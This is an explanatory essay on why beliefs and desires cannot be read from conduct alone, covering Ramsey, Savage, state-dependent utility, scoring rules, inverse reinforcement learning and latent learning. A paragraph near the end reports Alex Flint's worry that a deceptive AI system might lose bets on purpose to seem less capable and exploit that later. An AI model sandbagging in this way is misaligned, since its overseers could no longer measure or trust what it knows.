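People can usually use a fact for many purposes, but it may not help equally with each. A cook who wants to avoid arsenic can leave every unlabelled jar alone, while a rat-catcher who wants to use it has to find the right jar. Both know arsenic is a poison, but the rat-catcher needs to know more. Similarly, Russell's consul could post a letter to the Foreign Office but didn't know enough to walk there.

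### How much neutrality the arsenic example needs

People can combine an ordinary factual belief with either of two opposite desires, though some moral beliefs may be exceptions. This is the version of neutrality that can still be defended. It is weaker than Russell's because it allows that a change of purpose can destroy knowledge and that a fact can be more useful for one purpose than for another.

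The arsenic example compares different men, so it doesn't require any one man to keep the same knowledge while his purpose changes. It also works if the men only believe that arsenic is a poison, even if their belief doesn't count as knowledge.

The example still works if belief and desire are related. Rat-catchers learn about poisons because they want to kill rats, so someone who wants to kill rats is more likely than most people to know what arsenic does. An onlooker can use such connections to judge which combinations of belief and desire are likely.

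## Why the same conduct fits many beliefs

A belief does not lead to any particular action by itself, or even when combined with a desire, because people also act on their other beliefs. Philosophers call this belief holism. A man who wants to live and believes arsenic is a poison will still swallow some if he thinks the jar in front of him contains sugar. Russell's table leaves out such cases because it includes only one belief and one desire as influences on the man.

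### Belief as readiness to act

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to define belief by action while allowing for desire. In an article of 1932–33, he held that people believe a proposition if they have it in mind and are disposed to act as if it were true. His example was the belief that strawberries gave him indigestion. He would refuse them if he needed to stay healthy and accept them if he needed indigestion. In the doctoral thesis *Belief* (1970), Anthony O'Hear objects that someone can believe strawberries are indigestible, want to stay healthy, and still eat them because they taste good.

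By 1946 Braithwaite was writing about a believer's "springs of action", which include desires, motives and instinctive needs. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm quotes Braithwaite's new definition in *Perceiving* (1957). Roughly, a man believes a proposition if, when it matters to what he is doing, he acts in a way that will tend to satisfy his springs of action if the proposition is true, and will not if it is false. Someone who wants to live and avoids arsenic fits this definition well, because avoiding the powder keeps him alive if it is a poison and deprives him of a cure if it is a medicine.

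Chisholm's counterexample was people who have gone over Niagara Falls wanting to survive and believing, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep. Going over the falls was not a good way to stay alive, so they were presumably wrong about something else, such as what the drop would do to them.

He made the same point at greater length about a man called Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. Suppose we define this expectation as a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would upset. The definition fails if Jones meets his aunt but takes her for someone else, or takes a stranger for her. It also fails if he thinks the railway station is the bus terminal and is surprised to find her there, or if he isn't looking for her or has something more urgent to do. We can deal with each case by adding a condition about what Jones believes,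 notices or wants, but then we are no longer defining his expectation by behaviour alone.

In the same year, Peter Geach made a similar objection to Gilbert Ryle's claim that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. U. T. Place's *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999) quotes Geach's reply that Ryle was taking the gardener's wishes for granted, since the gardener might be a corrupt servant who wants to ruin the garden. Geach also mentioned Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing there bareheaded until a shower came. An onlooker would not guess that a man without a hat was expecting rain unless they knew that he wanted to get wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an example with a more ordinary motive, in which Gene leaves his umbrella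 at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

Desires are no easier to define by behaviour. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, credits Chisholm, Geach and Hilary Putnam with the observation that people may want something and do nothing about it because they don't know how to get it. Braithwaite hoped to discover a man's needs from his activity and from what left him restless or content, but this approach has the same problem as Russell's definition of desire. O'Hear points out that a man who breaks into a house with no jewels in it may be a robber who thought there were some, or a spy looking for documents.

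Place did not think that Geach had refuted Ryle. The current in a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict it, but physicists don't conclude that resistance is mysterious. Beliefs and desires might also be dispositions that produce behaviour only in combination. This is a fair defence of Ryle's view of what beliefs are, but an observer who sees only the behaviour still can't tell which belief and desire produced it.

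### Defining belief and desire together

If belief can only be defined in terms of desire, and desire in terms of belief, both definitions seem circular. Functionalists answer by defining all mental states together, each by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states.

The philosopher David Lewis explained the method with a detective story, which Stephen Stich retells in *The Theory-Theory*. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The detective adds that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that X and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but by the end they know what the names mean, because X, Y and Z are whichever three people did all these things.

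A functionalist could treat the arsenic example in the same way:

*There are two states, x and y, such that reading "poison" on a jar tends to cause x, despair tends to cause y, and someone who is in both states tends to swallow what is in the jar.*

Here *x* is the belief that the jar contains poison and *y* is the wish to die, but the sentence defines them without using the words "belief" or "wish". It does mention despair, so a complete version would need a third letter. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, whose technique Lewis adapted. Markus Schlosser argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can escape the circle in the same way, provided they accept that dispositions to behave have causes inside the agent.

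The method makes the definitions legitimate, but someone who only sees a man swallow the powder still can't tell what he believes. Without the label and the despair, the sentence would describe only two states that together lead people to swallow things. Believing that the powder is medicine and wanting to live would also fit that description. The causes distinguish this pair from believing that the powder is arsenic and wanting to die. An onlooker who saw the man read the label would have some evidence about his belief that doesn't depend on what he wants, but that evidence comes from what was written on the label, which is not part of his conduct.

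### Trading credence against utility

Beliefs and desires also vary in strength, and a weak belief can have the same effect as a strong one if more is at stake. O'Hear takes an example from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Some medical groups stopped dispensing a contraceptive pill while they waited for more evidence about its safety, and several doctors who supported this said they believed the pill was safe. Similarly, careful people treat every gun as loaded, even one they are almost sure is empty, so an onlooker could easily overestimate how likely they think an accident is.

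Decision theory makes this exact. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. Let *p*(*s*) be the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of doing *a* in that state. The expected utility of *a* is then:

EU(*a*) = the sum, over all states *s*, of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

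An agent who chooses the option with the highest expected utility is influenced by credence and utility only through their product. We can therefore replace *p* with any other credences *q*, as long as none of them is zero, and cancel the change by multiplying every utility by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*):

*q*(*s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Every option keeps its expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices.

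Suppose three people each have a jar of white powder that is either poison or medicine. Leaving the powder alone is worth 0 to each of them in either case.

| Agent | Credence that it is poison | Utility of taking it if poison | Utility of taking it if medicine | Expected utility of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −10 | +10 | −8 |
| B | 0.1 | −90 | +1.11 | −8 |
| C | 0.1 | +10 | −10 | −8 |

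A wants to live and thinks the powder is probably poison. B also wants to live but thinks it is probably medicine. He dreads poison nine times as much as A does and has little to gain from a cure. C, like Russell's man who is tired of life, wants to die and thinks the powder is probably medicine. All three leave the powder alone, and their preferences for doing so are equally strong.

Giving the agents more choices can help us tell some of them apart. Suppose there is a perfectly reliable test, and each agent can commit in advance to taking the powder only if it tests as poison, or only if it tests as medicine.

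| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Take it only if it tests as poison | −9 | −9 | +1 |
| Take it only if it tests as medicine | +1 | +1 | −9 |

C will agree to take the powder if it tests as poison, but A and B will not. Further conduct can therefore sometimes remove the ambiguity in Russell's example. But this assumes that all three agree about what the test shows. If C thought the results were reversed, he would expect a result of "poison" when the powder was medicine. He would then value the third option at −9 and the fourth at +1, as A does. Chisholm's point about Jones applies here too, because a choice shows what someone wants only if we know how they understand the options.

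A and B are harder to separate, because they agree on every row and will agree on any further option if we may rescale B's utilities for it in the same way. B's credence in poison need not be 0.1. If it is *q*, he matches A when taking the powder is worth −9/*q* to him if it is poison and 1/(1 − *q*) if it is medicine. With a credence of 0.5, for example, the utilities are −18 and +2. A's choices rule out only credences of exactly 0 and 1, because someone who was certain either way would not care about one of the two conditional options.

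Giving the two men more evidence does not help an observer tell them apart either. Suppose a cheaper test, which is right 95% of the time, indicates that the powder is medicine. By Bayes' rule, A's credence in poison falls from 0.9 to about 0.32, and B's falls from 0.1 to about 0.006. Both now take the powder. They still disagree about how likely it is to kill them, but B's greater dread of poison still offsets the difference.

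We could also ask them what is in the jar. Suppose A only wants to be right, so a correct answer is worth 1 to him and a wrong one 0. He says "poison". B says the same if correctly saying "poison" is worth 9 to him and correctly saying "medicine" is worth only 0.11. Similarly, a doctor may warn a patient about a disease she probably doesn't have because missing it would be much worse than raising a false alarm.

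A similar difficulty arises when researchers estimate beliefs from real data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to decisions by language models, reports that researchers can estimate expected utilities precisely from choices under uncertainty and still learn little about the underlying beliefs and utilities. In the paper's model, a change in beliefs can only approximately offset a change in utilities, and the paper does not claim that the two are impossible to separate.

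Knowing what someone wants may not be enough to infer what they believe. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample of balls had come from. Anyone who wants to be right should name the more probable cage. Two people who see the same balls will therefore both name cage A, even if one thinks it is 60% likely and the other 88%. If people always choose the cage they think more probable, a range of incorrect beliefs fits correct answers. Occasional mistakes make it possible to measure the strength of their beliefs, as long as the experiment includes cases where one cage was almost certain from the start.

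The problem grows when an agent's actions affect what happens next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how many numbers it takes to describe such an agent's conduct with how many it takes to describe its rewards, its patience and its beliefs about the results of its actions. With only two states and two actions, their formulas give 2 numbers for the conduct and 11 for the rewards, patience and beliefs together.

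### When the agent may also reason badly

A, B and C all choose what they think is best, but real people also forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about someone's goals without knowing how well that person reasons.

An agent can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function describes what the agent wants, and the planner, which includes any biases and false beliefs, turns those wants into conduct. If an onlooker already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, watching for longer or running more experiments would add nothing. The onlooker still has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

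Their first theorem is that *any* reward function will do. The proof takes one line. For any policy, there is a possible planner that ignores what the agent wants and produces that policy regardless. If a man always avoids arsenic, eats when he is hungry and looks both ways before crossing the road, all of these accounts fit:

- He wants to live and is good at getting what he wants.
- He wants to die and always does what serves that aim worst.
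- He wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way.
- He wants, at each moment, to make exactly the movement that he makes.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help here. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account has to reproduce the man's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The last two accounts on the list add almost nothing to that program. The sensible account must also say which parts of his conduct reflect his aims and which are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect its program to be longer. The second account's program is about as long as the first's, because it only reverses both the man's goal and his way of pursuing it.

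This second result is less secure than the first, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the sensible account would be the shortest. Somebody could invent a language in which the whole account is written "0". They say that their result holds for "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled which languages those are. Still, an onlooker who chose a language to make the sensible account shortest would have decided the answer in advance.

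The onlooker's mistake could matter a great deal to someone who wanted to help the man. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about how the man reasons, whatever a helper does might fall short of the best result for him by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Knowing what kind of mistake an agent makes does not always solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents whose way of discounting the future can make them change their minds as a reward gets closer, like someone who plans to save money and then spends it on payday. They prove that, in general, the conduct of such agents is not enough to work out what would be best for them.

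### What excludes the absurd readings

Many of these rival readings are absurd. Suppose an extra pound is worth the same to A whether the powder is poison or medicine. For B to make the same choices as A about money as well, a pound must be worth 81 times as much to B if the powder is poison as if it is medicine. Nobody values money like that. And nobody supposes that a man who has stayed alive for forty years has been trying to die the whole time. An onlooker who ignores such possibilities is sensible and almost certainly right.

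But the man's conduct can't exclude them, because they fit it perfectly. To exclude B, the onlooker has to assume that money, or some other prize, is worth the same whatever is in the jar, an assumption economists call state-independent utility. To exclude the man who always defeats his own purposes, the onlooker has to assume that people usually pursue their aims fairly sensibly, which some philosophers defend as a principle of charity. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They add that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

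Learning the assumptions from experience does not avoid the difficulty. People have watched many others and concluded that nearly all of them want to live, but a theory that reverses one person's goals and reasoning can do the same for the entire population.

The better evidence against a universal wish to die comes from sources other than conduct. People know something about what they want without watching their own behavior, and they have reason to think that others are built much like them. Biology also provides evidence, because animals that tried to die would have left few descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that human goals differ from what evolution selects for, but even a rough resemblance makes a universal wish to die very unlikely. An onlooker still can't tell from this whether a particular man is tired of life.

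Researchers who estimate what people want or believe from their choices also have to make assumptions that go beyond those choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences and its faults in decision-making together, but it assumes a particular form for each and starts by treating the two as independent. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, in the kind of model it studies, a researcher who has worked out decision-makers' utilities from their choices can also recover their initial beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong. Choices can therefore sometimes reveal beliefs, but this result holds only if people make decisions in the way the model assumes.

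A good fit does not show that the added assumptions are true. Rawat and Rust describe a common method in which economists assume they know how much one action in each situation is worth to the agent, then work out the value of the other actions from there. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates will be wrong too, but the model will still reproduce everything the agent did. The mistake may become apparent only when circumstances change and the agent does something the model did not predict.

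## Measuring belief by fixing what the agent wants

A man who wants to live may leave the powder in the jar alone because he thinks it is arsenic, and a man who wants to die may leave it alone because he thinks it is medicine. An onlooker who can't tell which man he is watching can offer something both probably want, such as money. Suppose the onlooker offers a choice between two tickets, one that pays £10 if a chemist finds that the powder is arsenic and one that pays £10 if it is medicine. If both men would like £10, perhaps to leave to their children, the first takes the arsenic ticket and the second takes the medicine ticket.

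This choice shows only which of the two a man thinks more probable. The traditional way to measure how strongly he believes something is to find the worst odds at which he will still bet on it. In "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called this method basically sound but inexact. An extra pound may be worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, some people enjoy betting while others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. Ramsey therefore set out to measure both desires and beliefs from choices alone.

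### Ramsey's method

The first step is to find a proposition that the man doesn't care about in itself. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral", though they have nothing to do with ethics. If two possible worlds differ only in whether the proposition is true, the man finds them equally good. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral.

The second step is to check that his credence in heads is one half. Suppose he prefers wine to beer, and the onlooker offers him a choice:

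- wine if the coin lands heads, and beer if it lands tails
- beer if the coin lands heads, and wine if it lands tails

If he thought heads more likely, he would choose the first, and if he thought tails more likely, he would choose the second. If he doesn't mind which he gets, his credence in heads must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the derivation in modern notation. Let *p* be his credence in heads, and let *W* and *B* be the utilities of wine and beer. If the two offers are equally good, then:

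*pW* + (1 − *p*)*B* = *pB* + (1 − *p*)*W*, so (2*p* − 1)(*W* − *B*) = 0

Because *W* and *B* differ, *p* is one half, assuming that his credences in heads and tails add up to one. The onlooker needs to know that he isn't indifferent between wine and beer, but not how much he prefers wine. Ramsey could therefore assign a number to a belief before assigning one to any desire.

In the third step, the onlooker uses the coin to measure the man's desires. Suppose receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving £100 has a utility of 100. If the man is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing, then £40 has a utility of 50. If he is also indifferent between £65 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or £40, then £65 has a utility of 75. The onlooker can keep halving the gaps in this way until the scale is as fine as necessary.

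The last step is to measure his other credences. The onlooker offers him either a certain sum or a ticket that pays £100 if the jar contains arsenic and nothing if it doesn't. The onlooker then looks for the sum at which he is indifferent, and calculates:

credence = (utility of the certain sum − utility of losing) / (utility of winning − utility of losing)

If he is indifferent at £65, his credence that the jar contains arsenic is 0.75. An onlooker who assumed he valued every pound equally would infer 0.65.

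This calculation assumes that £100 is worth the same to him whether or not the jar contains arsenic. That is usually true, but not if he has already swallowed some of the powder, because the arsenic ticket then pays only if he is dying and has little use for money. He may be almost certain that he has poisoned himself and still prefer the medicine ticket, so the onlooker would wrongly conclude that he thinks he is safe.

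Ramsey could reply that his prizes were, strictly speaking, whole courses of the world, not sums of money. "£100 and I have swallowed arsenic" is then a different prize from "£100 and I have swallowed medicine", and the two can have different utilities. But to compare them by tossing a coin, the onlooker would have to offer a toss that decides what the man has swallowed. Ramsey himself wrote that we could discover how someone ranks all possible courses of the world if we had the power of the Almighty and could persuade them that we had it.

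### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started instead with an agent's preferences between "acts". An act specifies what the agent will get in each possible state of the world, as does a ticket that pays £10 if the jar contains arsenic.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility. Only one set of credences fits the agent's choices, and only one set of utilities once a zero and a unit are fixed. This uniqueness holds only if we assume state-independent utility.

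Two of Savage's postulates concern this assumption. The third implies that a man who prefers one prize to another still prefers it supposing a particular event occurs, unless he doesn't care what he gets in that event. The fourth is that the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events he would rather bet on. Both are reasonable for a man betting on a stranger's jar, but a perfectly rational man can violate either.

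### Betting on whether one's wife will live

In a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs an operation she may not survive. The man would enjoy money less without her, so he might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

Suppose $100 has a utility of 100 to him if she lives and 50 if she dies. A ticket that pays $100 if she lives has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100, or 50. A ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads has an expected utility of only 37.5, because half of his chance of winning falls in the case where she dies. He chooses the first ticket, and an onlooker who assumes state-independent utility concludes that he expects her to live.

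In *Do bets reveal beliefs*, Baccelli (2015) makes the husband a surgeon. His wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have an operation, and she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Baccelli considers four ways her death might affect the value of money to him. In all four, *x* dollars have a utility of *x* if she lives.

| If she died, he would | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | His credence that she will live | What his bets suggest |
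|---|---|---|---|
| become cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent credence |
| renounce worldly things | −*x* | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| stop caring about anything | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| enjoy everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | A credence of 2/3 that she will live |

The cautious husband violates Savage's fourth postulate. Suppose he has a credence of 0.1 that his wife will survive and be home within a week. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on her being home within a week than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is 5. With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 is 1.5. The husband who renounces worldly things violates the third postulate, because he would rather have less money if she dies. In both cases, an onlooker could at least discover that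 something is wrong.

The other two husbands are more worrying because their preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. The onlooker will find a consistent set of credences and have no reason to suspect they are wrong. The last husband's wife would go into the operating theatre believing that her surgeon husband gave her two chances in three of living, when he thought she was as likely to die as to live. Baccelli concludes that, even when all the postulates hold, the onlooker can safely infer only that if the man cares what he gets in an event, his credence in that event is greater than zero. The rescaling argument led to the same conclusion about the man with the powder.

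Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes this reply and considers the problem still open.

### What an onlooker can do about it

Some decision theorists no longer try to separate belief from desire. They measure only the product of the two, which is enough to predict most choices. This may be all that an insurance company needs, and it would also suit someone who doubts that there is anything more to find out. Ramsey moved some way towards this view in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated credence no longer as a psychological quantity but as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. But the surgeon's wife wants to know how likely she is to survive, and she can't learn that from a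 prediction of her husband's bets.

Savage suggested describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died" count as different prizes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require the husband to rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and she has survived" even if she dies. Describing prizes this way would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance often find it useful to assume that money's value to people depends on their health.

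Another approach is to observe agents who can influence the event. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler give the example of someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land. This choice changes how likely they are to die, so it reveals something about how they value being alive. However, people who can influence an event are harder to bet with, since an archer who will win $100 by missing the target may miss on purpose. The approach also doesn't help with the husband in Baccelli's example, who has no influence over whether his wife survives.

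Karni and Schmeidler's own solution is to ask the agent about imaginary situations as well as real ones. In the case of the husband who would enjoy everything half as much, it works like this:

1. His real choices show that a ticket paying $100 if she lives is worth 50 to him, and one paying $100 if she dies is worth 25. These numbers combine his credences and his utilities.
2. The onlooker asks him to compare imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$100 and she has survived" and "nothing and she has died". The onlooker states all the probabilities, so his own credences play no part. His answers show that $100 would add 100 to his utility if she had survived and 50 if she had died.
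3. Dividing the first set of numbers by the second gives 50/100 and 25/50, so his credence is one half in each case.

The method requires his real and imaginary preferences to agree about which prizes are better in each state. It doesn't work for the husband who would stop caring about anything if his wife died, because there would be no utility to divide by. But it does show that he bets nothing on her death because money would then be worthless to him, not because he is sure she will live.

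Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed a related system that uses the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that because this distribution is arbitrary, the system does not guarantee a unique set of credences. Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does guarantee one, but it requires stranger comparisons.

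Karni and Schmeidler illustrate the difficulty with a football fan who can watch a match at the stadium or at home. He can easily say what he would do if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain, because he might really face that choice. But since he can't choose the weather, it is harder to see what choice would reveal whether he prefers sitting in the stadium in the rain to sitting at home while the sun shines. They still thought such comparisons were conceivable, and people can make them. Most husbands could say whether they would rather have a living wife and no money or a dead wife and $100. But an onlooker can learn this only by asking, and must then consider why the husband is answering. Baccelli accepts this limit and argues that if the agent can't influence an event, choices alone are not enough to identify what the agent believes about it.

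Baccelli's later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), argues that the problem affects some models of belief less than others and can be solved even if the agent has no influence over events.

Tsakas proposes a solution that uses only real bets. He reverses the roles in Aumann's example, so that the husband is paralysed by a serious illness and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover. He takes part in a trial of a new drug, and she learns that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which one he took. The onlooker can therefore offer her some bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets, money is worth the same to her whether she wins on the drug or on the placebo.

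Suppose these bets show a credence of 0.75 that he had the drug if he recovers, and 0.25 if he doesn't. Let *r* be her overall credence that he will recover. Because she thinks it 50% likely that he had the drug:

0.75*r* + 0.25(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* = 0.5

Her credence that he will recover if he had the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.25, the same as her credence in his recovery before the trial.

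The method needs an event that is related to his recovery but doesn't matter to her in itself. Tsakas acknowledges that he is replacing one assumption with another that is easier to defend, as economists do when they use instrumental variables. The calculation also depends on her believing the 50% figure. The onlooker can't check this by offering an ordinary bet on the drug, because she is more likely to win the bet if he recovers, and money is worth more to her if he does. Even so, the onlooker can be more confident that she believes what the doctors told her about the trial than that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

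### Penalties for wrong answers

Researchers often ask people to report their credence in a statement instead of offering them many bets. They then reward or penalise each person according to whether the statement is true, using a formula called a scoring rule. Under one common rule, a person who reports a credence of *r* receives a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the statement is true and *r*² if it is false.

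Suppose a man has a credence of 0.9 that the jar contains arsenic.

| Report | Penalty if it is arsenic | Penalty if it is not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

If he wants the lowest expected penalty, he should report exactly 0.9. More generally, if his credence is *p* and he reports *r*, his expected penalty is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *r* equals *p*.

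If he wants a high penalty, he should report 0, which is as far from his credence as he can get. If the jar does contain arsenic, his answer is completely wrong *because* he has good reason to think it does. An onlooker who assumes he wants a low penalty will conclude that he is certain the jar is harmless. Even an onlooker who knows he wants a high penalty learns less from him than from an honest man, because he would report 0 whenever his credence was above one half.

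### Whether the incentives make people truthful

Participants in experiments may not want to minimize their expected penalty. If the penalty is money, people who dislike risk can do better by reporting a number closer to one half than their real credence. Economists therefore developed the "binarized" scoring rule, in which the penalty determines the participant's chance of winning a fixed prize. Truthful reports are then best for anyone who wants the best chance of winning, whatever they think of risk.

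Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this rule works. They showed students a red urn and a blue urn, and told them the probability that a random draw would select the red one. The students then reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. A student who reported *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the selected urn was red, and 1 − *q*² if it was blue.

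Normally, experimenters assume they know what people want and try to find out what those people believe. Here the researchers gave the students the probability they were asked to report, so they could check the assumption about what the students wanted. They told every group that truthful reports would give them the best chance of winning, but gave each group different information about what those chances were. Each of the three groups below had about 60 students, who made one report in each of ten rounds.

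| What the students saw | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Their chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for their overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures for their chances | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who could see how the rule rewarded them were about twice as likely to make a false report as those who could not. In the first group, 85% made at least one false report, and these reports tended to be too close to 50%. Among students in another group, who learned about their chances only gradually from feedback after each round, the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

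Students may have made false reports because doing so can reduce the overall chance of winning only slightly. A student who knows that red has a probability of 0.8 and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. If she reports 0.7 instead, her chances are 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Some students may have accepted this small loss for a better chance of winning if the less likely urn was selected. One wrote that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn was selected, and mostly reported 50%. Others may have failed to work out the overall chance, which would explain why the calculator seemed to help, although the overall reduction in false reports could have been random.

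In a further test, Danz and colleagues asked students to choose between the pairs of chances without mentioning beliefs. A large majority did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. This is good evidence that the problem lies in the incentives rather than in the students' understanding of the urn question.

Such errors can change the conclusions of a study. The researchers also repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they gave participants no figures about the scoring rule, they replicated the original finding that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain why they entered more often. When participants saw the figures, the difference in reported confidence disappeared. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) found that the incentives in the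 most popular methods of measuring beliefs discourage truthful reports.

The most truthful group had only the researchers' word that honesty would pay. Their reports were more accurate because most of them were willing to follow that advice, not because they had calculated what was best for them. An experimenter can often rely on students to cooperate in this way, but a poisoner who wants to appear ignorant will not, and may choose the ticket that pays if the jar contains medicine, losing £10 to avoid suspicion.

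Alex Flint raised this problem when a reader suggested using bets to measure what an AI system knows. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure where they are available, but pointed out that a deceptive system might choose to lose money now to seem less intelligent and exploit that later. Larger stakes would help only if they outweighed what the system expected to gain by hiding its knowledge, and the onlooker would have to know the system's goals to set them high enough. Flint therefore hoped to learn what a system knows by examining its internal workings, though he accepted that this might be impossible.

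## Experiments that change what an animal wants

Suppose a man always leaves arsenic alone, and an onlooker can reverse what the man wants without telling him anything about arsenic. If he wanted to live and thought arsenic was a poison, he will now want to die and will take it. He will also take it if he wanted to die and thought it was a medicine, because he will now want to live. If he has never heard of arsenic, he will go on leaving it alone. A change in his behavior therefore shows that he has some belief about arsenic, but the onlooker must know which way his desire changed to tell which belief it is.

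Psychologists who study animals can often change what an animal wants and then check separately that the desire has changed. Someone who offers a bet has to assume that the other person wants the prize.

### Rats that explored a maze without food

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike held that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the response an animal has just made to it, while discomfort weakens that connection. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) summed this up as "success stamps in and failure stamps out". On this theory, a hungry rat that finds nothing at the end of a maze should learn little about the route.

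Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 by running hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day. The other two found none until the third day and the seventh day, respectively, and ate later in their home cages. They improved little while the maze had no food, but their errors fell sharply soon after they first found it.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported a similar experiment in 1930, using a maze with fourteen choice points. Some rats always found food, some never did, and some first found it on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after only one rewarded run, the last group did as well as the rats that had always found food, which had made eleven rewarded runs.

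Psychologists call this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) explains that Tolman distinguished learning from performance, and thought reward affects whether animals use what they have learned, not whether they learn it. If Tolman was right, Russell's method of scoring a rat's knowledge by its speed would have given these rats too low a score on day 10.

The critics had a good reply. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, notes that when another researcher repeated Blodgett's experiment, the unrewarded rats did improve, because they learned to avoid blind alleys. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed that this gives the correct turns a slight advantage, which food then magnifies. In their theory, a rat's tendency to make a turn is the strength of the habit multiplied by the rat's drive. Suppose the habit of turning correctly has a strength of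 0.6 and the habit of entering the blind alley 0.5. With a drive of 1, the tendencies differ by only 0.1. If finding food raises the drive to 5, they differ by 0.5, and the rat makes far fewer mistakes.

This explanation also separates what the rat has learned from what motivates it to act. But here the rat has learned only to prefer certain turns, and it need not know where they lead.

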